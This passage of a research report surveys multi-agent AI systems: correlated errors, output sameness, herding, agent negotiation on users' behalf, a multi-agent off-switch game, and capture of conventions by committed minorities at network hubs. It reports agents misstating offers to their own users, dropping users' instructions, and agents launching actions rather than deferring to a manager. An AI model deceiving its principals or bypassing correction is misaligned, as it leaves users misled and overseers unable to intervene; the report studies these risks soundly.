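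$$\frac{1}{n^2}\Bigl[n\,p(1-p) + n(n-1)\,r\,p(1-p)\Bigr] = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

The average of $m$ independent agents would have variance $p(1-p)/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

This is $n$ with no correlation and 1 with perfect correlation. For 100 agents with $r = 0.3$, it is 100/(1 + 99 × 0.3) = 100/30.7, or about 3.3.

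Adding agents hardly helps because averaging cancels the errors that agents make separately but not the ones they share. As $n$ grows, the variance falls towards $r\,p(1-p)$ and the effective number rises towards $1/r$, which is 3.33 in this example. Ten agents have an effective number of 2.7, the next 90 add about 0.6, and a million more would add less than 0.1. Lowering the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2 would help far more, raising the effective number for the same 100 agents to 4.8. The formula is exact only if all agents have the same error rate and all pairs have the same correlation. Otherwise it is an approximation that uses the average correlation.

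In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated how many independent judges nine models from seven families were equivalent to when judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges like them could not raise that number above 2.6. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, while a majority of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people, and a third of the items were those that divided people most, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. Across three sets of questions, the equivalent number of independent judges was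 4.0 to 5.8 for humans and 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

The effective number is less useful for predicting votes, because it ignores whether agents that are wrong give the same wrong answer. If four agents out of ten find the right answer and the other six give six different wrong ones, the right answer still wins. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that voting can therefore succeed in open-ended reasoning, where there are many ways to go wrong, despite substantial correlation between agents. Multiple-choice questions have few wrong options, so wrong answers coincide more easily. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly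 on 98.4% of the questions.

The effective number of agents also doesn't measure how often all agents fail at once. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time. In one population, all three are wrong on a quarter of questions, and exactly one is wrong on each remaining question. In another, all three are right on a quarter of questions, and exactly two are wrong on each remaining question. If these errors are spread evenly across the agents, any two agents' errors are uncorrelated in both populations. The effective number is therefore 3 in both, even though all three agents fail together on 25% of questions in the first population and never in the second.

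Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that the correlations between pairs of models predicted. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. This rate matters more for resilience than the average correlation because it shows how often a user could find no correct second opinion anywhere on the market.

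### Sameness from shared training

Companies disclose too little about their training for outsiders to establish why rival models make the same mistakes. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, suggest that the companies may share data sources or train on text that other models wrote. They also found that models give similar answers to requests that have no right answer, such as requests for slogans or stories. They collected 26,000 such requests from real chatbot conversations, gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, and gathered 50 answers per model to each request.

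To compare the answers, Jiang and colleagues turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the closest possible match. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

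*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that these scores exaggerate the sameness. Answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so they look similar even when their ideas differ, as when one metaphor compares time to a river and another to a thief. Pairs of answers with different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs from the answers that Jiang and colleagues collected exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. It is strong for metaphors about time, where the river appeared in 80% of answers from 15 newer models and in 90% of a large sample of the original answers. But the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and neither team measured how often people would choose it.

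*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares people with 16 models on simpler choices, such as naming any letter or any city. For every model, two copies gave the same answer more often than two people did.

Anthropic saw the same tendency in agents with longer tasks. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random had at least a 35% chance of using the same name, although they could have chosen almost anything. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". More than half of the agents in another group, which had to create something impressive, built either a compiler or a program that simulates light. Although these agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects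 ran into similar failures.

The consequences were worse in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. The agents settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which lowered their total reward. All these agents were versions of Claude with similar instructions. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, because they will have different histories and often run on different models. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would.

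### Sameness from interaction

Agents can also become alike by responding to each other. *PACE* (2026) describes a way to distinguish this effect from that of question difficulty, which also makes agents right or wrong together. The experimenter runs several separate debates on the same question. If two agents in the same debate are right together more often than two agents from different debates, the excess comes from their communication.

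The largest experiment on such influence is reported in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026). It adapted Music Lab, an earlier experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. The agents did not converse. Each saw 48 song titles, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. For each of 13 models, the researchers set up one world in which 1,440 agents chose independently and 16 worlds in which 720 agents each saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. In eight of those 16 worlds, the most popular songs were also listed first.

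Early popularity reinforced itself among the agents. When agents saw only the counts, their recommendations moved about nine times as far from independent choice as people's downloads had in Music Lab. When the list was also ordered by popularity, they moved about four times as far. For all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents in the ordered lists predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did. In 15 of 16 Music Lab worlds, people's choices were closer to independent choice in the second half of the experiment than in the first. With ordered lists, the average change among agents was close to zero.

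More capable models herded less. In the ordered lists, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while the small model Gemma 3 4B herded more than eight times as much. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the best current models may herd even less. The comparison with people is rough, because people listened to songs while agents read lyrics. Each world contained copies of only one model, so it is unclear whether a mixed population would correct itself.

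Conversation can also narrow the range of ideas. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of agents discuss 20 topics and write more than 10,000 research proposals. They measured variety with the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct proposals. Groups of agents that played junior researchers without a leader scored 8.1, while groups that played experts from different fields scored 4.7. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven raised the score only from about 3.1 to 3.3. When groups had no hierarchy, agents in senior roles produced more variety than those in junior roles, so seniority alone did not cause the narrowing. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute it to the way the agents interact and not to the underlying models.

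*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on how far a better structure can help. The researchers left three copies of a model to talk for 1,000 rounds without a topic, and repeated this three times with each of five models. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of what they said soon stopped changing. On a scale where 0 means no change, the last 500 rounds were on average only 0.19 away from the first ten. In a separate comparison with Reddit discussions of the same topics and length, the human discussions moved 0.14 further from their starting point than the agents' did.

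None of 13 remedies, including different instructions, larger groups and a mix of model families, reliably widened the range of ideas. Making the models choose words more randomly could even narrow it. At the highest randomness setting, one small model used about 36 times as many different words as at the lowest, but a measure of how far its conversation moved fell from 0.15 to 0.02. A single model talking to itself showed much the same pattern, so the cause may be that models keep reading their own output, whether or not other models take part.

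Chen and colleagues compared the final proposals of separate groups, while Kong and colleagues followed single conversations over time. Changing who talks to whom may therefore make groups differ from each other without stopping a long conversation from becoming repetitive. Kong's agents also had no goal and hardly any contact with the outside world, so the result applies more directly to closed groups, such as agents that propose and review research ideas without testing them, than to agents on a marketplace, which see new listings every day.

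### What the measures miss

Embeddings mix ideas with topic and style, which is why Schaeffer and colleagues had to ask how similar two different ideas normally look. An alternative is to sort the answers into kinds and calculate the entropy of their shares $p_i$. This also gives an effective number:

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr)$$

The effective number is 3 when three metaphors are equally common, but also when 80% of answers use the river and 20 other metaphors have 1% each, so the share of the most common answer is needed too. The result also depends on how the answers are sorted. For answers about time, Schaeffer and colleagues found an effective number of 6.2 when they counted every metaphor, and 1.9 when they left out answers that offered several to choose from.

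The Vendi score doesn't require sorting the answers, because it calculates entropy from how similar they are. Two identical answers score 1, two unrelated answers score 2, and two with a similarity of 0.8 score about 1.4. When Chen and colleagues asked five experts which of two sets of proposals was more varied, the score matched their judgement 87% of the time. But the score is usually computed from embeddings, so it can rise when the wording changes and the ideas don't. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, a related measure of variety nearly tripled, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

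To measure herding, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares each option's share $p_i$ under social influence with its share $q_i$ when agents choose independently:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

If two songs each get half of the independent recommendations, and influence changes this to 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.19. If every agent would have chosen the same song anyway, the divergence is zero. The measure detects only the sameness that interaction adds, so a complete monoculture can get a perfect score.

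Another weakness of measures of shared error is that they require someone to know the right answers, and in a working marketplace often nobody does. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution. For example, they ask two models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing the right answer. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and at least 11% could be proven false by this check alone. The check misses consistent mistakes, such as when both models accept that 61 is larger than 72 and reject that it is smaller.

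### When a diverse population does better

The comparison with science in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, by the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo, draws partly on mathematical models of groups. People with different methods search different parts of a problem, and one can continue where another gets stuck. Diverse groups are also slower to give up on unpopular ideas. In the 1950s, an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause of stomach ulcers, and research on the idea nearly stopped. A few dissenters kept pursuing it, and it turned out to be right. Finally, a group can have both cautious and speculative members, while a single researcher finds it hard to be both.

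All of this also applies to researchers that are AI agents, as long as they think differently from one another. One objection is that differences between agents are superficial, and some evidence supports this. Mixing model families did not broaden the conversations that Kong and colleagues studied, and it barely reduced the shared errors that Gorbett and colleagues measured. But Ballestero and colleagues found that different models chose the same answer less often than copies of one model did, and that giving agents different personas also reduced agreement. Such differences can matter when agents choose among equally good options, even if they do little to prevent shared mistakes.

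Diversity may also lower average quality. The leaderless junior groups produced the most varied research proposals, but these averaged 7.9 out of 10 for quality, against 8.5 for the interdisciplinary experts'. That can suit someone who will pick the best idea from many, but not someone who needs every answer to be sound. Chen found that a diverse group beats repeated answers from one model if the models are equally good, but that combining models rarely beats the best single model on tasks with checkable answers. In Kohli's tests, the best judge roughly matched the panel of nine or beat it by up to 6.5 percentage points.

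These comparisons are about what is best for one user. If every user sensibly picks the best model, they all become exposed to the same mistakes, and the loss falls partly on people who had no say in the choice. An ecosystem may therefore need more variety than its users would choose for themselves.

The last objection, that diversity makes coordination harder, has the clearest support. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded subjects for giving the same answer as their partner, copies of one model matched 72% of the time and people 31%. When they rewarded different answers, the copies matched 27% of the time and people 4%. Pairing different models reduced matches in both games, which hurt performance in the first and improved it in the second. The two driving models that blocked an emergency vehicle would have done better if they had been trained the same way.

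In hiring, by contrast, Ballestero and colleagues calculate that firms can hire fewer highly productive people when their agents rely on the same kind of information. In their example, half the applicants are highly productive, and two firms each have jobs for a quarter of all applicants. If both firms' agents judge applicants by their CVs, 69% of the people hired are highly productive. If one agent reads CVs and the other reads reference letters, the figure is 73%, although the two sources are equally informative.

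Agents that only need to avoid making the same choice can sometimes do so even if they run on the same model. When Ballestero and colleagues told models to list many valid answers and pick one at random, their answers matched less often. Agents that share a job queue could likewise wait a random time before retrying. Randomness helps much less when agents share a false belief, such as trust in forged reviews.

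## Responsiveness to the people affected

Varied agents serve varied interests only if each one does what its own user wants. A man selling his bicycle, for example, tells his agent how much he hopes to get and how soon. The agent writes a listing, bargains with buyers' agents within the marketplace's usual terms, and sells the bicycle. If something is wrong with the deal, he has to notice it, complain, and find somebody who can change it. His wishes can get lost at any of these steps. People who gave no instructions, such as a child on a street full of delivery vehicles, depend entirely on complaint and correction.

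### What gets lost between a user and an agent

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, measured how much users gain by staying involved while an agent negotiates for them. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games, such as the sale of a used car. In one version, the agent was given its user's preferences and then bargained alone. In the other, a language model played a user whom the agent could consult and who had to approve the deal. Involved users got 13.7% more on average than users whose agents bargained alone. Users who spoke only at the start got 7.0% more, and users who sent only replies such as "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing.

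Most of the gain came at the other side's expense, in games where two sides split a sum of money or haggle over a price. There was no clear gain in the two games where both sides can profit by swapping things they value differently. Only one side had a user present, and the advantage might disappear if both did.

The agents also misled or pressured their own users in 14.3% of games. One told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. A user who relies on such reports cannot correct the agent.

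Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, judged agents by the duties that American law imposes on a human representative, such as loyalty, confidentiality and staying within one's authority. Seventeen models with downloadable weights negotiated refunds, bills and sales for a simulated user, and 48% of their agreements breached at least one duty. A simple rule-based program reached the right outcome without a breach in 92% of scenarios, which shows that the tasks were feasible, but the best model did so in only 75%. The program normally captured 70% of the available gain. When it added one sentence revealing the worst terms its user would accept, it got exactly those terms and the gain fell to zero. However, Liu made the other side exploit such disclosures more aggressively than today's agents do.

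A closed deal is weak evidence that an agent served its user. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), agents built on each of the five models tested closed at least 97.5% of deals. Yet when only one side was well informed, that side got the smaller share of the gain.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 trial in which AI agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 employees who had volunteered, each with a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals for a week, and nobody could intervene. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, after which the employees exchanged the goods.

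Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, but only one counted. Two versions, including the one that counted, used only Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. The participants did not know about this difference.

| | Effect of having the stronger agent |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 |
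| Chance of selling a listed item | +6.6 percentage points (could be chance) |
| Price of the same item, as seller | +$2.68 |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | −$2.45 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 (could be chance) |

The average price was about $20, so the stronger agent was worth roughly an eighth of the price to either side. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. The estimated price effects may be somewhat too high, because Opus might also have been better at finding good opportunities.

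People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice. Participants rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06 on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) says people missed the disadvantage because they could not see the deal they might have got. That would be true in an ordinary market, but Anthropic showed the participants the results of all four versions before they ranked them, so the disadvantage was hard to spot even with the results side by side. Still, 28 people are too few to show that nobody noticed, and some may have cared more about which things they got than about a few dollars.

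Instructions about bargaining made little difference. Some participants wanted a friendly agent, and others told theirs to start with very low offers. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for it did not pay less. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of models, because people chose their own instructions. The agents did follow instructions about style, such as one employee's request for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, so an agent can visibly follow an instruction without changing the result.

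The participants were colleagues who volunteered, and little was at stake, whereas real markets will contain people who try to exploit weak agents. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a similar price gap outside Anthropic's office, in simulated consumer sales where buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more to strong sellers.

### People who write their own descriptions

Before an agent bargains, it chooses whom to deal with, and that choice may depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the listing. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave five models pairs of descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a language model, and asked which they would recommend. The models saw each pair in both orders. Thirteen research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written each description.

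| | Models that chose GPT-4's text | People who chose GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The comparison with people helps test whether GPT-4 simply wrote better descriptions, in which case people should have preferred them as often as the models did. But only six people judged each category, so the human figures are rough. The gap was smaller when the older GPT-3.5 wrote the text, and for films there was no gap. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", in which people must pay for a good model to write for them or risk being passed over.

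In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data and found little reason to expect that a seller passed over by one agent would do better with an agent from another company. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general taste for model-written text would predict. That difference could be due to chance, and the data make one of more than about 4 points unlikely. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the question, as he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. The choice of agent may matter more in hiring. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang found that models preferred résumés they had written themselves to those written by people or other models, with a bias of 68% to 88%.

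Labels may work in the opposite direction from style. *Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, describes an experiment in which models favoured literary texts that carried a human author's name, 2.5 times as strongly as people did. The models that Laurito and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have different preferences.

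### Terms that nobody authorised

Even agents that represent people perfectly can together produce a result that nobody asked for. Baronchelli borrows Thomas Hobbes's distinction between the "actor", who represents someone, and the "author", the person represented. What the actor agrees to within its authority binds the author. This describes a single bargain between two agents well. But thousands of bargains also produce going prices and standard terms that no author authorised, and these limit what everyone can agree to afterwards.

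Suppose buyers' agents on the bicycle marketplace give up the right to return a bicycle whenever this lowers the price a little. Each buyer asked for a low price, so each deal is authorised. Sellers' agents then start to treat any request for this right as a sign of a difficult customer, and after a few months hardly anyone offers returns. A buyer who would pay for the right can no longer get it. No person or company decided this, so it is unclear who she should complain to.

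Prices can drift in the same way when pricing programs learn not to undercut each other. Baronchelli cites simulated markets where sellers running on language models did this too, and where small, harmless-looking changes to their instructions affected how far prices rose.

Customs and going prices emerged without anyone setting them long before AI agents existed, so it is not wrong in itself when they emerge that way among agents. But people who haggle for themselves notice when customs change and can object early, while people whose agents haggle for them see only the outcome. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) warns that as agents get better at coordinating, their agreements may become harder for people to oversee or interrupt. Agents have even settled conflicts with each other by dropping their users' instructions.

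### When markets respond to preferences

An economist might argue that competition solves these problems, because users can leave an agent that bargains badly, and if enough buyers want a right of return, some seller will profit by offering it. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) models users who shift their demand between competing services based on past experience. Agents can also make it easier to find a good offer. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which agents choose businesses for customers, even two small models did well with a perfect search function.

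The reply is right when users can judge what they got, can switch to something different, and bear the consequences of the deal themselves. Buying a standard new bicycle at a known price comes close to meeting all three conditions. Project Deal casts doubt on the first condition for second-hand goods, and people who don't notice a bad result have no reason to leave. The second condition fails if all agents prefer model-written text, because switching then doesn't help a buyer who would rather hear from sellers who write for themselves. The third fails when a child who is not a customer of anyone involved breathes a delivery vehicle's fumes.

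Competition also improves only what the choosing party rewards. In *Toolflation* (2026), seller agents distorted simulated markets for software tools by rewriting the tools' descriptions to attract buyers' agents, and the researchers tracked unsupported claims in these descriptions. Laurito and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker's argument that perfect competition eventually removes the effect of biased employers, but they add that bias can persist in later models that include friction, such as the cost of searching. Even a market that works well gives more weight to people with more money to spend.

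### Agents that resist correction together

When neither competition nor complaint prevents a bad result, somebody has to step in, and the agents have to let them. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains why a single agent might allow this. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide. Suppose it wants what the person wants, and thinks an action is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 8. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If the agent waits and the person permits the action only when it is good, the average is 5, so the agent prefers to wait.

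People make mistakes, however, and this makes waiting less attractive. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, assume that a person approves an action of value $u$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-u/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. If the agent's estimate of the value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is willing to wait exactly when

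$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The agent defers if it is unsure enough about the action and trusts the person enough. With $\sigma$ and $\beta$ both at 1, it defers when the expected value is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Agrawal and colleagues then consider two agents that each control an advertising campaign under one manager. Each can launch its campaign without permission, wait for the manager, or scrap it. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the profit is 0.4 times what the first would earn alone plus 0.6 times what the second would. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other campaign to lose 0.48. Since 0.48 is below 0.5, either agent would wait if the other scrapped its campaign. The table gives the profit each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first. It omits scrapping a campaign, which is always worse.

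| | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 launches |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 waits | 0.39, 0.40 | −0.18, 0.39 |
| Agent 1 launches | 0.41, 0.03 | −0.10, 0.10 |

Agent 1 does better by launching, whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 then does better by launching too (0.10 against 0.03). Both then have a lower expected payoff than if both had waited. Each launches because the manager might otherwise mistakenly run only the other's campaign. The agents have not conspired, and neither is trying to preserve itself.

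The problem disappears when the total profit is the sum of the campaigns' separate profits. The other agent's choice then changes the value of all of an agent's options by the same amount, so a group of any size accepts correction if each member does. But a small departure from additive profits can be enough to undo this result. For example, an agent might expect 0.4 from its own campaign, with a bonus of 0.15 if both campaigns run. It waits when the other agent does not launch. If the other agent does launch, its own launch is worth 0.55, which is above the limit, so it launches as well.

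Several assumptions make correction easier. The agents share the manager's goal and serve only one principal, and the manager knows the true profits. Agrawal and colleagues expect more trouble when there are several principals. The agents also know each other's beliefs, decide at the same moment and cannot communicate, and these assumptions could make correction easier or harder. The result also requires that the manager is fallible and that the agents can override the switch. If the manager always picked the best option, waiting could never be worse. A switch the agents could not override would solve the problem for one firm, but in an ecosystem it would have the same drawback as a central halt.

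This mathematical result concerns idealised agents and does not show how often real ones would behave this way. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Science of Agent Networks* lists coordinated resistance to modification or shutdown among the dangers the foundation wants to fund tests for. Agrawal and colleagues suggest dividing up work so that the agents' combined effect is roughly the sum of their individual effects, or rewarding agents for waiting together.

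### Measuring responsiveness

There is no standard way to measure the responsiveness of a whole ecosystem. The three measures proposed here are a synthesis and have not been tried together.

An assessor can measure how far outcomes move when preferences change. Suppose the share of buyers who ask for a right of return rises from 20% to 50%, and the share of sales that include one rises from 15% to 24%. Outcomes have moved 9 points for a 30-point change in preferences, a ratio of 0.3. To rule out other causes, the assessor should change the requests of some randomly chosen groups and not others. Liu uses a similar idea within single negotiations. In 30% of the situations, the user tightens the limit partway through, and an agreement that meets only the old limit counts as a breach. A ratio of 1 is not always the right target, because buyers want lower prices and sellers want higher ones. The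 assessor should also ask people who have no agent what they want, since outcomes can closely track the preferences of a market's users without reflecting those of their neighbours.

The time that correction takes is hard to measure because people who never notice a problem never complain. With users' consent, an assessor could plant errors, such as small overcharges, and track whether they are corrected. If 40 out of 100 are corrected within two days and the others never are, the average time for corrected errors is at most two days, but that average leaves out the 60 that were never corrected. It is better to report the share corrected within a fixed period, and to record separately how long it took to notice the error, reach somebody and get it fixed. Project Deal suggests that noticing could be the slowest step.

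For people harmed by the combined actions of many agents, Baronchelli asks, "can you reach someone with the authority to put it right?" The share of affected people who can is a useful measure if it counts everyone affected. Suppose a faulty delivery schedule harms 700 users of a platform and 300 residents without accounts. If 630 of the users and none of the residents can reach someone who can change the schedule, the share is 63%, although the platform could accurately report 90% for its users. Reaching a help desk that has no power to fix the problem does not count. Courts, appeals and liability rules can raise the share, but it may be zero for terms that emerged from many separate bargains. Any seller can restore the right of return for its own bicycles, but there may be nobody with the authority to restore it across the marketplace.

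## Capture of a population by a minority of agents

The right of return disappeared from the bicycle marketplace without anyone deciding to abolish it. Sellers could also abolish it on purpose by running a few hundred agents that never agree to returns. They would need enough other agents to start treating "no returns" as normal, but they would not have to hack those agents or own the marketplace.

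A convention is a way of acting that agents follow because others follow it. A committed minority is a group of agents that always promote the same convention. Most of the evidence on how large this minority must be to change the convention of a whole population comes from a very simple game.

### The naming game

In a study later published in *Science Advances*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a language model play the naming game. Each interaction has four steps:

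1. The experimenters draw two agents at random.
2. Each agent sees a list of ten letters that can serve as names, in random order, and a record of its last five interactions, including both players' choices and its score.
3. Each agent picks a name without knowing the other's choice.
4. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.

Nothing rewards agents for agreeing across the whole population, and their instructions do not mention a population. At first, two agents rarely match. But an agent almost always repeats its name after a match and switches after a failure (99.4% and 97.3% of the time in a version with two names). A name that gets ahead by chance therefore produces more matches, and more agents adopt it. With three of the four models tested, all the agents were using one name by round 15, after at most about 30 interactions each; the oldest model took longer.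 Conventions also formed among 200 agents, and with 26 names to choose from.

### Preferences that no single agent has

Some names won far more often than others, even though all were equally good. When agents based on Llama 3.1 had to choose between the letters Q and M, they had no clear preference in their first interaction, choosing M 50.8% of the time. By their third interaction, they chose M 56.3% of the time because their response to failure favored M. After two failed interactions with different letters, an agent adopted its last partner's letter 85% of the time if that letter was M, but only 45% if it was Q.

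In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) repeated the game with socially loaded words. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Four models had nearly identical individual preferences between "her" and "his", but populations of two of them settled on "her" and populations of the other two on "his".

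Larger populations were also more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63% of runs in the smallest populations shown and 100% in the largest. For one model and word pair, the outcome became certain only at around 10,000 agents. A test with a few dozen agents can therefore make an outcome look uncertain when it is certain at full scale.

Running a language model for every choice in such large populations would take too much computation. But if agents choose between two words and remember up to five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after each of these memories, and their simulated agents look up these probabilities instead of running the model. These agents behaved much like agents that ran on the models directly.

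### Critical mass

The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that overturns an established convention. To measure it, experimenters start with a population in which all agents use the same name and remember no other. They add committed agents, which always use a different name, and see whether the rest switch. They repeat this with minorities of different sizes.

A simplified example shows why there is a threshold. Suppose each ordinary agent uses the name that most of its last five partners used. If 10% of the population is committed to a new name, an ordinary agent has a 0.9% chance that at least three of its last five partners were committed. The few agents that switch raise the new name's share to 11%, where it stops. If 20% are committed, the first agents to switch raise the share to 25%. This leads more agents to switch, and the share rises to 28%, then 31%, until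 everyone uses the new name. The threshold in this example is about 16.5%. If agents remember eleven partners instead of five, they are less likely to meet a majority using the new name by chance, and the threshold rises to about 24%.

The best-known experiment with people found a similar figure. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) paid 194 people in ten online groups to choose the same name as each other for a pictured face. Once a group had agreed on a name, a committed minority began to push another. Every minority of 21% or less failed, and every minority of 25% or more won over most of the others. In one case, a single extra person made the difference. The participants behaved as if they remembered their last 9 to 13 interactions, which fits the calculation above. Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% threshold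 is not universal, and that emotional attachment to a convention could make it harder to overturn.

Across four AI models, Flint Ashery and colleagues found thresholds from 2% to 67%. The range is wide mainly because a population gives up the name it would normally reject much more easily than the one it would normally choose. In the simplified example, the threshold would fall from 16.5% to 3% if agents adopted the new name after only two of their last five partners had used it, and rise to 40% if they waited until four had.

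The 2% figure for Llama 3 is one committed agent among 48, while the 67% figure for Llama 2 is a majority. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned their weaker name even with no committed agents present. Differences in memory may also account for some of the range, since the Llama 3 agents remembered only three interactions and the others remembered five.

### Where the committed agents sit

In all these experiments, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the recorded choices of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 to simulate 1,000 to 100,000 agents on four kinds of network:

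- a network in which everyone can meet everyone;
- a network in which every agent has exactly four contacts;
- a fairly even network, with at least four contacts per agent and 4.8 on average;
- a very unequal network, with at least four contacts per agent, 8.6 on average and up to 100 for the hubs.

They measured critical mass in populations of 10,000 agents, using eleven pairs of words. A convention counted as overturned if the population switched in at least half of 200 runs. On the two uneven networks, they placed the committed agents at the best-connected positions, at the worst-connected ones or at random. The table gives the median thresholds across all models and word pairs, along with the corresponding number of agents out of 10,000.

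| Position of committed agents | Very unequal network | Fairly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% (260 agents) | 6.4% (640) |
| Random | 16.0% (1,600) | 12.8% (1,280) |
| Poorly connected | 34.9% (3,490) | 15.4% (1,540) |

An attacker who can choose its positions on the unequal network therefore needs about a sixth as many agents as one who can't. Attacking the hubs took the fewest committed agents with every model and word pair, although the thresholds varied widely. Some Llama conventions were overturned by between 1 and 32 committed agents, or collapsed without any. In 27 cases, at least 95% of the population had to be committed.

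Hubs matter mostly because other agents meet them so often. By a rough calculation from the network's statistics, the 260 best-connected agents fill about 16% of the places in all interactions (each interaction has two), as do 1,600 agents at random positions or the 3,490 worst-connected agents. On the fairly even network, the three groups each fill 12% to 13%. Because the minority's share of encounters is what counts, a marketplace operator who only counted suspicious accounts would underestimate a small group that controlled the agents handling ratings or payments. Accidental faults also spread fastest through these agents.

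Tests in which everyone meets everyone cannot detect this danger, because no agent is better connected than another. They can also overstate robustness when the committed agents sit at random positions, as these median thresholds show:

| Model | Convention under attack | Everyone meets everyone | Four contacts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Stronger word | 16.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | Weaker word | 10.2% | 5.1% |
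| Phi-4 | Stronger word | 28.8% | 12.8% |
| Phi-4 | Weaker word | 26.2% | 10.2% |
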